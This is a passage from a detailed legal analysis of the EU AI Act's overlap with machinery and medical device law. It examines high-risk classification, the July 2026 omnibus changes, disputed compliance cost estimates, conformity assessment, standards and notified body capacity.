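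Parliament and the Council took a similar view in recital 37 of the July 2026 regulation. They wrote that the AI Act complements sectoral law "without duplicating" it because it deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency. The Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 explaining how companies can use the three articles. Yet in recital 42 they accept that applying the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation together "might lead to overlaps", and they give this as a reason for moving machinery. Recital 5 also allows for cases in which sectoral law already protects people as well as the AI Act does. Recital 37 is therefore better read as describing the AI Act's purpose than as finding that no duplication exists.

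DIGITALEUROPE replies that neither Article 8(2) nor Article 43(3), which combines the assessments, removes the burden. In its view, a combined procedure "reduces administrative steps but cannot eliminate substantive duplication", because the AI requirements still apply in full, even where sectoral law already covers the same issue. It adds that shortages of notified bodies and standards can make the combined procedure unavailable in practice.

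How strong this reply is depends on what a manufacturer actually does twice. If both laws require a risk process and one process satisfies both, the engineers do the work once. Someone still has to read both texts, show how the file meets each requirement, and repeat the comparison when either law changes. This is a greater burden for a firm of 50 people than for one with a large legal department, but it is far less work than doing everything twice. The three articles help much less where the laws' terms differ, as they do for modifications, because the manufacturer still needs two analyses even if it can put them in one file.

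For products that remain in Section A, the July 2026 regulation adds Article 2(13) to the AI Act. Under it, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where companies can skip or reduce particular AI Act duties because sectoral law protects people at least as well. This resembles Germany's lex specialis clause, but the Commission makes the comparison instead of the manufacturer. The new rule covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, but not Article 72 on monitoring after sale, where the overlap with the MDR is one of the largest.

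The omnibus changes have not satisfied critics of the AI Act. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls them "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the EU has mainly gained time.

Section B would also not necessarily end the duplication. The BDI and Bitkom both see a "particularly pressing risk of double regulation" in the car industry, whose laws have been in Section B from the start. They fear that when the Commission writes AI requirements into the approval rules for vehicles, carmakers will face duplicate documentation, audits and risk management. Bitkom wants to remove the car laws from Annex I altogether. The same duplication could arise for machines and medical devices. Section B does allow the Commission to adapt the wording to each sector, and the result depends on how well it does so.

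### The €31 billion estimate

In its April Q&A, DIGITALEUROPE estimated the burden of the "dual-track system" at €31 billion over five years for 2.2 million European manufacturers. It cited the Commission's methodology, in particular the study behind the 2021 impact assessment.

The same total appeared five years earlier in Mueller (2021), *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, which predicted that the AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. His estimate covered the whole AI Act as the Commission first proposed it, including recruitment, credit scoring and all the other sensitive uses. DIGITALEUROPE doesn't cite him, but he is probably the source because the totals match. Its director general also repeated the 20% figure in Bonefeld-Dahl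 (2026), *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article that mentions the €31 billion only in its headline.

Mueller took his inputs from the Commission's supporting study, and the researchers behind it objected to how he used them. The study had put the yearly cost of compliance at about €30,000 for an average AI product, or roughly 17% of the investment in it, according to DataGuidance. In CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), the researchers suspected that Mueller had multiplied this 17% by the highest available forecast for all AI investment in Europe between 2021 and 2025. They considered this wrong because only high-risk systems face the main costs, and the study had assumed that these make up 10% of AI systems. They added that the 17% also applies in full only to a company that did none of the required work before.

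CEPS concluded that the €31 billion estimate "grossly exaggerates" the cost. Tech Monitor reported that the Commission also called it "flawed", but that the think tank behind the forecast stood by it. CEPS was defending its own work, but its first objection is easy to check. If only 10% of AI systems are high-risk, the €31 billion falls to about €3 billion over five years. Its second objection matters even more for this dispute, because the full 17% does not apply to a medical device maker that already analyses risks and runs a quality system.

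An earlier DIGITALEUROPE paper, *The Executive Brief* (2025), gives a lower estimate of €3.3 billion a year, assuming the AI Act covers 10% of AI products. Over five years, that is €16.5 billion for all sectors together, about half of what the association later gave for manufacturers alone.

The 2.2 million figure is also a problem, because Bonefeld-Dahl's article shows that it covers all manufacturing companies in Europe. Most of them, such as bakeries and furniture makers, will never sell a product with high-risk AI. If all 2.2 million did share the €31 billion equally, each would pay about €14,000 over five years, or €2,800 a year.

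That is far from the cost DIGITALEUROPE gives for a company with 50 employees, which would spend €600,000 upfront and €150,000 a year, or €1.35 million over five years. At that rate, €31 billion would cover about 23,000 companies, or 1% of the 2.2 million. Both figures can be true only if about 99% of the manufacturers pay nothing, or if many pay much less than the small firm in the example.

### The cost for a small firm

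In their March letter, the associations gave two estimates of the initial cost for a small or medium-sized company and attributed the lower one, €319,000, to the Commission's own analysis. In December 2023, DIGITALEUROPE wrote that compliance would cost a company of 50 people around €300,000, again citing the supporting study (DIGITALEUROPE (2023)).

Much of this cost probably comes from quality management. CEPS explained that the study put the cost of an entirely new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. A company pays the full price only if it has no such system, and it doesn't pay again for its next product. Device makers already need a quality system under the MDR, so they would mostly have to extend it.

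This is a problem for the double regulation argument because the estimate doesn't reflect the costs of companies that already have a quality system, and those are the companies that can complain of duplication. A company without a quality system may face costs this high, but the AI Act isn't duplicating anything for it.

The higher estimate, €600,000, has a weaker basis. The letter refers to a study for the German AI Association, an industry group: Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), *European AI Standards*. They interviewed 23 organisations, from start-ups to companies with 4,000 employees. Bonefeld-Dahl's footnote shows how DIGITALEUROPE reached the total:

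- €300,000 in annual operating costs
- more than €200,000 for certification
- €100,000 for staff

In the study, these amounts come from different companies, none of which reported the total. The €300,000 is the top of a range that legal technology firms gave for their annual costs. The certification estimate comes from one medical technology company. The €100,000 is what AI providers expected to spend each year on compliance staff. Two of the three amounts recur every year, yet the letter presents the total as an initial cost and then adds up to €150,000 for each following year, so it may count some costs twice. Software for law firms isn't an Annex I product, so moving product laws between the two sections would not change its costs.

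The associations also warned that costs of €600,000 would cut small companies' profits by 30 to 40%. Mueller claimed in a 2021 report that costs of €400,000 would cut them by 40%, according to The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021). For the same company, €600,000 would cut profits by 60%. Either the associations had a different company in mind, or they attached an old percentage to a new cost. CEPS suspected that even the €400,000 came from simply adding the highest set-up cost of a quality system to a year's maintenance.

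Small companies may still have reason to worry about compliance costs. The consultancy Intellera objected in *The AI Act* (2022) that the Commission had calculated these costs as a fixed proportion of the AI market, without distinguishing between companies that develop AI and companies that use it. Intellera instead modelled one AI provider with 150 employees and a turnover of €23.2 million. Modelling a single company is a better way to assess the burden on small companies, because a compliance officer costs about the same whether a company sells ten devices or ten thousand. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel similarly report that founders of start-ups with fewer than 20 employees expected to spend 10 to 20% of their time on standards.

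But none of these estimates separates the cost of duplication from the cost of the AI Act as a whole. If all the high-risk obligations survived a move to Section B, as DIGITALEUROPE insists they would, companies would still pay for bias tests, logs and human oversight. The move could save only what they spend on overlaps, which nobody has estimated.

### What companies report

The largest companies have supported the complaint but added little detail. In an open letter during the final negotiations on the omnibus, the heads of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens called for industrial AI without overlapping rules and double bureaucracy. heise online's *Wake-up call from industry* describes a broad appeal about competitiveness that also covered merger law and intellectual property. The article mentions no product that the AI Act had delayed.

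The interviews by Hacker and colleagues are more useful because named companies describe their own situation. The study draws on 15 interviews and a workshop in September and October 2025. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, published it with support from the German AI Association. Julia Hoxha, who runs the digital health company Zana Technologies, feared "redundant assessments" unless compliance with the MDR also counts towards the AI Act. She added that a start-up in her field has to hire a regulatory officer on its first day, along with its chief technology officer. Doreen Soeder, head of compliance at the health software company Tiplu, considered human oversight the only "really new" element in the AI Act.

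Soeder's remark can support either side. If nearly everything else is familiar, the AI Act repeats a lot of existing law, but a company like hers should also find most of the Act easy to comply with. The bank N26 saw an overlap of about 90% between the Act's conformity assessment and German risk management rules for banks. However, banks fall under Annex III, so this example doesn't apply to machines or medical devices.

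Hacker and colleagues concluded that most of the trouble for companies came from the way the AI Act combines with other EU laws, including the MDR and the Machinery Regulation, rather than from the Act itself. They therefore suggested moving the Section A laws to Section B. They added a safeguard that industry had not proposed, under which a sector whose law lacked suitable AI rules by 2 August 2028 would return to Section A.

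Many of the difficulties in the earlier interviews by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel stem more from uncertainty than from duplication. One manufacturing company could document its AI development but didn't know which performance tests the authorities would accept. A healthcare company knew that its imaging tools were medical devices but was unsure how the rules would apply once it added software that processes language. Standards and guidelines would help both, whichever section of the AI Act's Annex I lists their product law.

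Bonefeld-Dahl gives the most concrete case of an abandoned product. At night, animals kept triggering a factory's safety light barriers and stopping production. The manufacturer developed an AI camera that could tell people from other objects, looked at what the AI Act would require, and dropped the project. The requirements she lists include technical documentation, evidence on bias, security tests, monitoring after sale and a data protection impact assessment.

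She doesn't name the company, so outsiders can't check the story. It is plausible, but it doesn't show much duplication. The data protection assessment comes from the EU's data protection law, which would apply in any case. Evidence on bias is relevant in a factory because if the camera fails to recognise someone who is crouching or wearing dark clothes, the machine keeps running. A careful engineer would test for this under machinery law too. The AI Act would have added formal evidence and paperwork, and that was apparently enough for the company to decide that a useful safety device wasn't worth building.

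## Would AI in these products still count as high-risk?

Moving a product law from Section A to Section B does not change whether the AI in a product counts as high-risk, because Article 6(1) of the AI Act applies the same test to both sections. It changes the legal consequences of being high-risk. The test excludes more AI than the debate about machines suggests, and the result often depends on a phrase in the Machinery Regulation or the MDR.

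### The two conditions

Under the official text, which the Commission reproduces in the European Commission's *Article 6*, AI in a product is high-risk only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. The AI system is itself a product under one of the laws in Annex I, or its provider intends it as a safety component of such a product.
2. The sectoral law requires that product to undergo a third-party conformity assessment before it goes on sale.

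A program that reads scans is itself a product, so it meets the first condition without being a safety component. AI inside a machine usually has to be a safety component to meet that condition. The AI doesn't have to come with the product. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), software updates, add-ons and remote services can all be high-risk, and so can AI in consumer goods.

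The second condition leaves much of the decision to sectoral law. If that law lets the manufacturer assess the product without an outside assessor, the AI inside is not high-risk, even if someone's life depends on it. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) criticise this design in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which checks the competence of testing and certification companies. They point out that most sectoral laws sorted products into risk categories before anyone expected AI in them. Adding AI can make a product more dangerous without moving it into a stricter category.

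The July 2026 regulation kept both conditions and added one exception. A product that needs a third-party check only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, no longer meets the second condition.

### How machinery law decides the class

The Machinery Regulation sorts machines into three groups and lists two of them in its own Annex I, which is separate from Annex I of the AI Act.

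Part A of that annex lists six categories for which a notified body must always take part. According to a European Parliament summary of the regulation, four are mechanical: detachable drive shafts, their guards, lifts for servicing vehicles, and cartridge-operated tools such as some nail guns. The other two concern AI. They are safety components that rely on machine learning to keep people safe and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving", and machines with such systems built in.

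Part B includes certain saws and presses, and protective devices that detect people. Manufacturers may assess these products themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body. Manufacturers can assess all other machines themselves, so AI in those machines does not meet the second condition.

Lawyers disagree about Part B. Read literally, Article 6(1) covers only products that must have a third-party check, which excludes those whose manufacturers can avoid the check by following standards. Many businesses relied on this reading, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

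The Commission rejects it in the draft guidelines. In its view, the test is whether the product faces "enhanced regulatory scrutiny" before sale, and having to use harmonised standards counts as such scrutiny. The Commission expressly includes the machines in Part B. It relies partly on the new toy safety regulation, whose recitals contain the same reading for toys.

Jacobs and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the AI Act itself. Article 43(3) lets manufacturers of products with high-risk AI skip the third-party check only if they also follow standards for the AI requirements. If the option to skip the check meant the AI was never high-risk, this rule would apply to nobody.

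That argument is hard to answer, and Recital 20 of the July 2026 regulation strengthens it. The recital mentions products that contain high-risk AI but whose manufacturers can still choose a standards-based procedure. Such products could not exist under the literal reading. Still, lawmakers did not change the wording of the second condition, and a court could read it literally. The guidelines are not binding. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*.

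### How the MDR decides the class

The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. The main provision for software is Rule 11 in Annex VIII, under which the class depends on how badly a decision based on the software's output could harm the patient.

| Purpose of the software | MDR class | Notified body | AI Act class, if the software is an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
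| Information for diagnosis or treatment, where a decision could cause death or irreversible harm | III | Yes | High-risk |
| The same, where a decision could cause serious harm or lead to surgery | IIb | Yes | High-risk |
| Other information for diagnosis or treatment | IIa | Yes | High-risk |
| Monitoring of bodily processes | IIa, or IIb for vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger | Yes | High-risk |
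| All other medical software | I | Generally no | Generally not high-risk |

AI that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients is therefore almost always high-risk. This status depends on sectoral law, so if lawmakers moved one kind of software from class IIa to class I, it would normally stop being high-risk without any change to the AI Act.

The high-risk classification also has a gap for custom-made devices, which a manufacturer makes for one patient on prescription. Among these, the MDR requires a notified body only for class III implants. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made diagnostic software whose errors could kill the patient. It would belong to class III but escape the high-risk label because it is not an implant. They call this a failure of legislative design that needs urgent correction. Moving the MDR to Section B would not close the gap, since the test for high-risk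 status would stay the same.

### What the label does in Section B

The high-risk label triggers the AI Act's duties for products in Section A, but almost none of them for products in Section B, because Article 2(2) lets only a few articles apply there. The July 2026 version keeps the classification test and the other provisions that already applied. It mainly adds Article 60a, which lets member states allow such products to be tested in real conditions, and a rule on AI already on the market. None of these provisions requires manufacturers to examine training data, build in logs or provide for human oversight.

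High-risk classification matters as much after the move as before, because it decides which AI the new sectoral rules have to cover. The requirements that the Commission must write for machinery apply only to AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1). AI that is not high-risk is subject to neither the AI Act's high-risk duties nor their replacement in machinery law.

The same would hold for medical devices under the proposal that is still pending. A program that helps diagnose patients would still count as high-risk as long as its classification under Rule 11 requires a notified body to assess it. Shaverdov, Volkwein and Grau (2026), in *AI based medical devices*, expect essentially only the MDR to apply to most of these products under the proposal, which is correct for the duties.

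The outcome is less clear for devices that are high-risk on two grounds. Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency can be a medical device, and emergency triage is also one of the sensitive uses in Annex III. Article 2(2) limits how much of the AI Act applies to Section B products that are high-risk under Article 6(1), with no exception for those that also appear in Annex III. Read literally, it would exempt a triage program that is a medical device from most of the AI Act, while one that isn't would have to comply in full. Lawmakers probably did not intend this, but the text does not rule it out.

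### The definition of "safety component"

Before July 2026, Article 3(14) of the AI Act defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or one whose failure or malfunction "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The Act didn't explain what a safety function was.

The new version keeps both alternatives and adds that a component fulfils a safety function if its "intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to people's health and safety or to property. According to recital 7 of the July 2026 regulation, the old wording was so unclear that it risked making too many AI systems high-risk.

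The recital then excludes AI meant solely for:

- user assistance
- performance optimisation
- service efficiency
- automation
- convenience
- quality control unrelated to safety

A new Article 6(1a) makes this a binding rule. Article 6(1b) limits the rule by counting AI as a safety component, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger health and safety.

The provider has some control over the first alternative because it sets the intended purpose in the instructions, the technical file and the advertising. It has much less influence over the second, which depends on how the product is built and what happens when the AI goes wrong. The European Commission gives the example of AI that controls when lift doors close. Its purpose may be to move people efficiently, but it is a safety component because a malfunction could injure someone in the doorway. AI that makes a gas boiler burn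 more efficiently is also a safety component if a fault could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. AI that only plans heating times is not, because the worst result is a cold room or a high bill.

The Commission counts missed detections, false alarms, late responses and performance that declines over time as failures, as well as crashes. However, the danger must be more than theoretical, and purely financial loss or inconvenience is not enough.

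The new definition probably didn't change much. In its draft guidelines, the Commission explained the old definition in nearly the same terms, with a similar list of functions that do not count as safety functions. It published them on 19 May, twelve days after negotiators had agreed on the omnibus, so it may have followed their text. Even so, the second alternative was already in the old definition and still covers most of the dangerous cases. Manufacturers mainly gained certainty about harmless functions.

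The rules may now cover fewer systems, because Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety, while Article 3(14) still covers harm to property. Suppose an AI system exists only to speed up production, and its failure could wreck an expensive machine but could not hurt anyone. Article 3(14) includes it, but Article 6(1a) seems to exclude it and Article 6(1b) doesn't bring it back, so it is probably no longer a safety component.

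### Would a narrower definition exclude braking systems?

VDMA wanted to go further by borrowing a limit from the Machinery Regulation, under which a safety component must be "not necessary in order for that product to function" or replaceable by normal parts. That limit currently has no effect on the AI Act, because the European Commission considers only the Act's own definition relevant. VDMA's wording also left out danger to property.

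VDMA's limit makes sense for an ordinary safety part. A saw still cuts without its guard, so the guard is a safety component and the blade isn't. The limit works less well for AI that both operates a machine and protects people. In a driverless forklift, one system may do the steering and prevent collisions with people. The forklift cannot drive without that system, so under VDMA's limit the system might not count as fulfilling a safety function.

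VDMA applied the limit only to the explanation of a safety function, though, not to the alternative about dangerous failures. Read literally, its proposal would still have covered the driverless forklift, because a failure could injure someone. To match machinery law, as it said it wanted to, the association needed to restrict both alternatives. Lawmakers did not adopt the limit.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) warn that any further narrowing of "safety component" could take AI-supported braking out of the high-risk category. They imagine a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, and nobody can later find out whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was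 at fault.

The current definition doesn't do that. Article 6(1a) excludes only aspects of user assistance that have nothing to do with safety, so calling a braking system "user assistance" would not be enough to exclude it. A manufacturer might also argue that a failure endangers nobody, since the driver can always brake. That argument is weak if drivers have learned to rely on the system, and it doesn't help if the system's purpose is to prevent collisions. The unionists' concern is reasonable as a warning about future amendments, but for forklifts today, the second condition is the greater obstacle to high-risk status.

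### A forklift that brakes for people

Some forklifts could have a camera and a trained model that recognises people and applies the brakes. This system exists to prevent injuries, so it is a safety component under both the old and the new definition. The Commission gives a very similar example, a vision system that stops or slows a robot when someone enters its work area.

An ordinary forklift is in neither part of the Machinery Regulation's Annex I, so its manufacturer can normally assess it without a third party. The braking system brings the forklift into Part A only if the system has "self-evolving" behaviour. If the model keeps learning from data collected in the warehouse, its behaviour is clearly self-evolving and the AI is high-risk.

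But the manufacturer may train the model before sale and then leave it unchanged. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery*, by the testing company Intertek, says a model with fixed parameters may still qualify if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. That would cover nearly all machine learning that performs a safety function. This broad reading would bring Intertek more work, and it stretches the word "evolving", which normally implies change. If the term covers only models that change after sale, the forklift's AI would not be high-risk, even though its failure could kill someone.

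Whether the system is high-risk could also depend on how it is sold. On the Commission's reading, the same fixed model falls under Part B and is high-risk if a supplier sells it separately as a device for detecting people, but it might not be if the truck's manufacturer builds it in. The same uncertainty applies to the factory camera that Bonefeld-Dahl described, so its developer may have given up the project over duties that did not apply to it.

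A forklift manufacturer would be safest to assume that the AI in its forklifts is high-risk. Under the law before July 2026, the manufacturer would have had to prepare for the AI Act's requirements. Now the requirements are to come from machinery law.

### Software that reads scans

The tumour program is much easier to classify. It is itself a medical device, so it meets the first condition whether or not it is a safety component. Under Rule 11 it belongs at least to class IIa, because doctors use its output for diagnosis. A missed tumour can mean irreversible harm or death, which points to class III. Classes IIa, IIb and III all require a notified body, so the program is high-risk under the AI Act whichever of them applies.

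The program was also high-risk before July 2026, and it would remain so if the MDR moved to Section B. Its manufacturer currently has to prepare for duties that the AI Act imposes directly. After the move, it would instead have to follow whatever AI requirements the Commission had written under the MDR.

### A machine that only optimises throughput

A packaging machine might use AI to adjust the speed of its conveyor belt so that it packs as many boxes per hour as possible. This only optimises performance, so the AI has no safety function. If a separate limiter keeps the belt within a safe speed, a fault in the AI only reduces the factory's output. The AI is not a safety component and is therefore not high-risk in either section.

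Without the limiter, a fault could make the belt run faster than the guards can handle and injure a worker. The AI would then be a safety component under Article 6(1b), but it would probably still not be high-risk. The AI categories in Part A cover only systems that ensure safety functions, which this one doesn't, and an ordinary packaging machine is not in Part B. The manufacturer can therefore assess the machine without a third party, so the second condition is not met.

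The clause on dangerous failures therefore covers less AI in machines than it appears to. It matters mainly for machines that are already on one of the two lists for another reason, as some presses are. The manufacturer of the packaging machine must still prevent the injury under the general rules of machinery law, but neither the AI Act nor the new AI requirements for machinery would apply.

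## How would the checks before sale change?

Moving a product law from Section A to Section B leaves the sectoral conformity assessment in place, but changes what the assessor examines and which assessors qualify. Under Section A, a notified body must check the product against the AI Act's requirements and show that it is competent in AI. Under Section B, the notified body applies only sectoral law, including any AI requirements the Commission has added to that law.

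### How an assessment works under Section A

Article 43(3) of the AI Act sets out the procedure for Section A products. From August 2028, the maker of a new program that looks for tumours in scans would have to take these steps:

1. It chooses a procedure from the MDR. Most device makers use Annex IX, under which a notified body audits the quality system and examines technical files. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), by the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, shows that at least 91% of MDR certificates rest on this annex.
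2. It adds what the AI Act requires beyond the MDR to its quality system and technical file, such as the origin of the training scans.
3. It applies to a notified body that is competent in both medical devices and AI.
4. The notified body audits the quality system and checks the program against the MDR and Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act.
5. If the program passes, the notified body certifies it. The manufacturer then signs one declaration of conformity and affixes one CE marking.
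6. The notified body returns for regular audits.

For the AI part of the assessment, Article 43(3) gives the notified body several powers from Annex VII of the AI Act. The body can demand full access to the training and test data where it needs them. If the manufacturer's tests don't convince it, it must run its own. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model, including its parameters. If the program fails the assessment because of its training data, the manufacturer has to retrain it before applying again, so a company that had used scans from too narrow a group of patients could not solve the problem with a warning in the manual.

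These powers were already in the AI Act before July 2026. The regulation of that month, which was meant to simplify the rules, added a duty for the notified body to assess the quality management system under Article 17 and to keep auditing it. The old version of Article 43(3) mentioned only the requirements for the AI system. The recitals describe the addition as a technical correction, but it makes the check before sale slightly broader.

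Both versions of Article 43(3) provide for one procedure, not the two DIGITALEUROPE claimed. After negotiators agreed on the omnibus in May 2026, Team-NB confirmed that an "integrated procedure" remains the plan for medical devices, referring to joint guidance from the EU's coordination groups for medical devices and for AI. Team-NB's members would carry out these assessments and would probably earn more from two procedures than from one, which makes its statement more credible.

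DIGITALEUROPE also warns that a manufacturer that can't find a notified body qualified under both laws may have to hire two, or be unable to sell its product at all. Article 43(3) doesn't provide for splitting the work between two bodies, so a manufacturer whose notified body lacks AI competence would more likely have to switch to another. Switching could be slow and expensive, but because of a shortage of qualified assessors rather than a second procedure.

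### When can manufacturers assess their own products?

Some Section A laws, including toy law, let manufacturers skip the notified body if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. For example, a company that makes a ride-on toy car whose AI brakes for obstacles could normally assess the car itself if it followed the toy standards.

If the AI is high-risk, Article 43(3) of the AI Act lets the company do its own assessment of the car only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Common specifications are technical rules the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing. The condition makes sense because nobody outside the company checks how it has interpreted the law, and a standard at least gives it fixed tests and design rules to follow.

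The July 2026 regulation kept this condition but clarified that the high-risk classification does not affect which procedures are open to the manufacturer. The manufacturer doesn't have to choose a third-party assessment "only because the product includes a high-risk AI system", unless sectoral law requires one. According to Recital 20, manufacturers can continue to rely on harmonised standards where sectoral law allows it.

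The high-risk label doesn't force the toy company to go to a notified body, but a lack of AI standards can. Although the new sentence, read alone, might suggest that the company needs only the toy standards, lawmakers left the condition about AI standards in the same paragraph, and recital 20 assumes that the manufacturer uses standards to comply with both laws. VDMA supported the clarification and also wanted the law to accept "other recognised means" besides harmonised standards, but lawmakers did not include those words.

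None of this affects the maker of the tumour program, because the MDR requires a notified body for it whatever standards the manufacturer follows. Manufacturers of some machines did have the option to self-assess, but Article 43(3) has not covered machinery since July 2026. The condition now matters mainly for products such as toys and radio equipment, which have been a small part of the German debate.

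### Where do the AI standards stand?

JTC 21, a joint technical committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the AI standards. By early December 2026, it had completed one standard that gives a presumption of conformity with part of the AI Act. That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as not specific to any sector. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

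EN 18286 helps companies comply with Article 17, but self-assessment depends on standards for Articles 8 to 15. So if the AI Act's product duties applied today, the toy company still couldn't assess its car itself.

Some of the standards it would need are still drafts. JTC 21 sent CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18228, to national members for comment in May 2026. A draft on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, reached the same stage that month, more than eight months after its due date. The catalogue entry iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists 12 January 2027 as the cybersecurity standard's publication date.

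Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 under development. The published ones include a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists, neither of which a manufacturer needs for a conformity assessment. BDI (2026) warned that companies would depend on "up to 35 harmonised standards". If that number comes from JTC 21's whole work programme, it overstates what any one company needs. BDI also estimated that a company needs at least 12 months to implement a single standard. On that estimate, the standards would have to be ready by August 2027 for manufacturers to use them when the duties begin.

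The standards bodies have tried to speed up their work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a decision that lets them skip the final vote if national members approve a draft during the comment stage. The committee then deals with the remaining comments in the next version. This saves time, but companies may have to design products to a text that the committee is already revising.

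According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a published standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed whether it accurately reflects the AI Act. EN 18286 became applicable about three months after its adoption. If the cybersecurity standard appears in January and takes as long, manufacturers could rely on it from about April 2027. DIGITALEUROPE expects that many of the AI standards will not give a presumption of conformity. The first one, on quality management, has passed the review, but that subject may be easier to standardise than accuracy or human oversight. A manufacturer that wants to assess its own product needs standards for all the requirements, so it has to wait for the last one.

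In writing standards, the committee also settles questions that the AI Act leaves open, such as how to measure robustness, and the public has little insight into how it does so. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

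The July 2026 regulation requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and sectoral law together, for products in both sections of Annex I. A device maker could then follow one document instead of comparing two. The Commission must make the request "without undue delay", but the regulation sets no date.

### Are there enough notified bodies?

For the tumour program, the supply of notified bodies matters more than the standards. In April 2026, DIGITALEUROPE reported, citing Team-NB, that only about 20 of 44 notified bodies for medical devices planned to seek designation under the AI Act. The total of 44 was probably already out of date, because an earlier survey by the Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) and its partners covered all 53 bodies designated under the MDR, the IVDR or both.

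Nobody seems to have published a newer count of the notified bodies that plan to apply under the AI Act. If about 20 of the 53 plan to, the share is 38%, not 45%. These shares are only a rough guide to capacity, because one large notified body can handle more applications than several small ones.

BDI says the bodies that assess machinery and medical devices are already working at full capacity. Team-NB's survey shows that by 2025 its members had received 3,076 applications under the IVDR and issued 2,104 certificates. Some of that gap is normal because assessments take time, but it leaves limited capacity for additional work on AI.

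Team-NB has warned about a shortage of designated bodies since at least April 2025. In October 2025, it said that having too few could "massively hinder" the regulation of AI, Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup*. The AI Act's rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but Team-NB complained after the May 2026 agreement that legislators had let almost two years pass largely unused. It said that designation could begin only after the EU and the member states adopted implementing acts, possibly in early 2027.

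That leaves little time, because DIGITALEUROPE says certification under the MDR takes 12 to 24 months. To have a certificate by 2 August 2028, a manufacturer would have to apply between August 2026 and August 2027. Even if designation took only a year, a notified body that began the process in early 2027 would not be ready until 2028.

An exemption for existing products should reduce the pressure. Under Article 111(2), the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to an AI system that was on the market before 2 August 2028 unless its design changes significantly after that date. Recital 39 of the July 2026 regulation extends this to new units of the same type and model. A tumour program already on the market could therefore stay on sale without an AI assessment, and the shortage would mainly delay new products and major updates. The exemption also gives companies a reason to launch before the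 deadline and to put off improvements afterwards.

### The remedies of 2026

Lawmakers tried to speed up designation by letting a body submit one application and go through one joint assessment to work under both the AI Act and a Section A law. The authority responsible for the sectoral law normally handles the application, and the body can reuse documents from its earlier designation. If several Section A laws already cover its work, one AI Act designation is valid for all of them.

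The single application is available only if the sectoral law provides for it. The MDR, which dates from 2017, doesn't seem to contain such a procedure yet. BDI had asked lawmakers to remove this condition and to let authorities check only what was missing from an existing designation. The final text keeps the condition but requires authorities to build on existing procedures and avoid unnecessary duplication.

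Before July 2026, Article 43(3) let a sectoral notified body without an AI Act designation assess AI, with no time limit, if the authorities had checked its independence and AI competence when designating it under sectoral law. The July 2026 regulation keeps this power but requires the body to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Recital 18 describes the power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026.

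This may help fewer notified bodies than it appears to, because it covers only those whose existing designation included a check of their AI competence. DIGITALEUROPE says most have not had one. The 18 months also end about six months before the product duties start. If the power lapses then, as the recital suggests, a body still waiting for its designation would have to stop assessing AI just as demand peaks. But the article itself sets only a deadline for applying, so a body could argue that it keeps the power while its application is pending.

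Under the new Annex XIV, designations also depend on codes for products and technologies. To assess the tumour program, a notified body would need the code for medical devices, AIP 0111, and the one for AI that processes images and video, AIH 0204. If the program also used a generative model to draft the doctor's report, the body would probably need AIH 0301 as well. BDI opposed the technology codes because it found their boundaries unclear and feared they would fragment designations. The technology codes should make it less likely that an expert in sensor data assesses an image model, but they could also leave fewer bodies available for each product.

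### The same steps under Section B

Article 43 of the AI Act doesn't apply to Section B products, so only the sectoral procedure remains. For machinery, this has been the law since 27 July 2026. A manufacturer chooses a procedure from the Machinery Regulation, and any notified body involved needs to be designated only under that regulation. Annex XIV of the AI Act has product codes for the 11 laws left in Section A but none for machinery.

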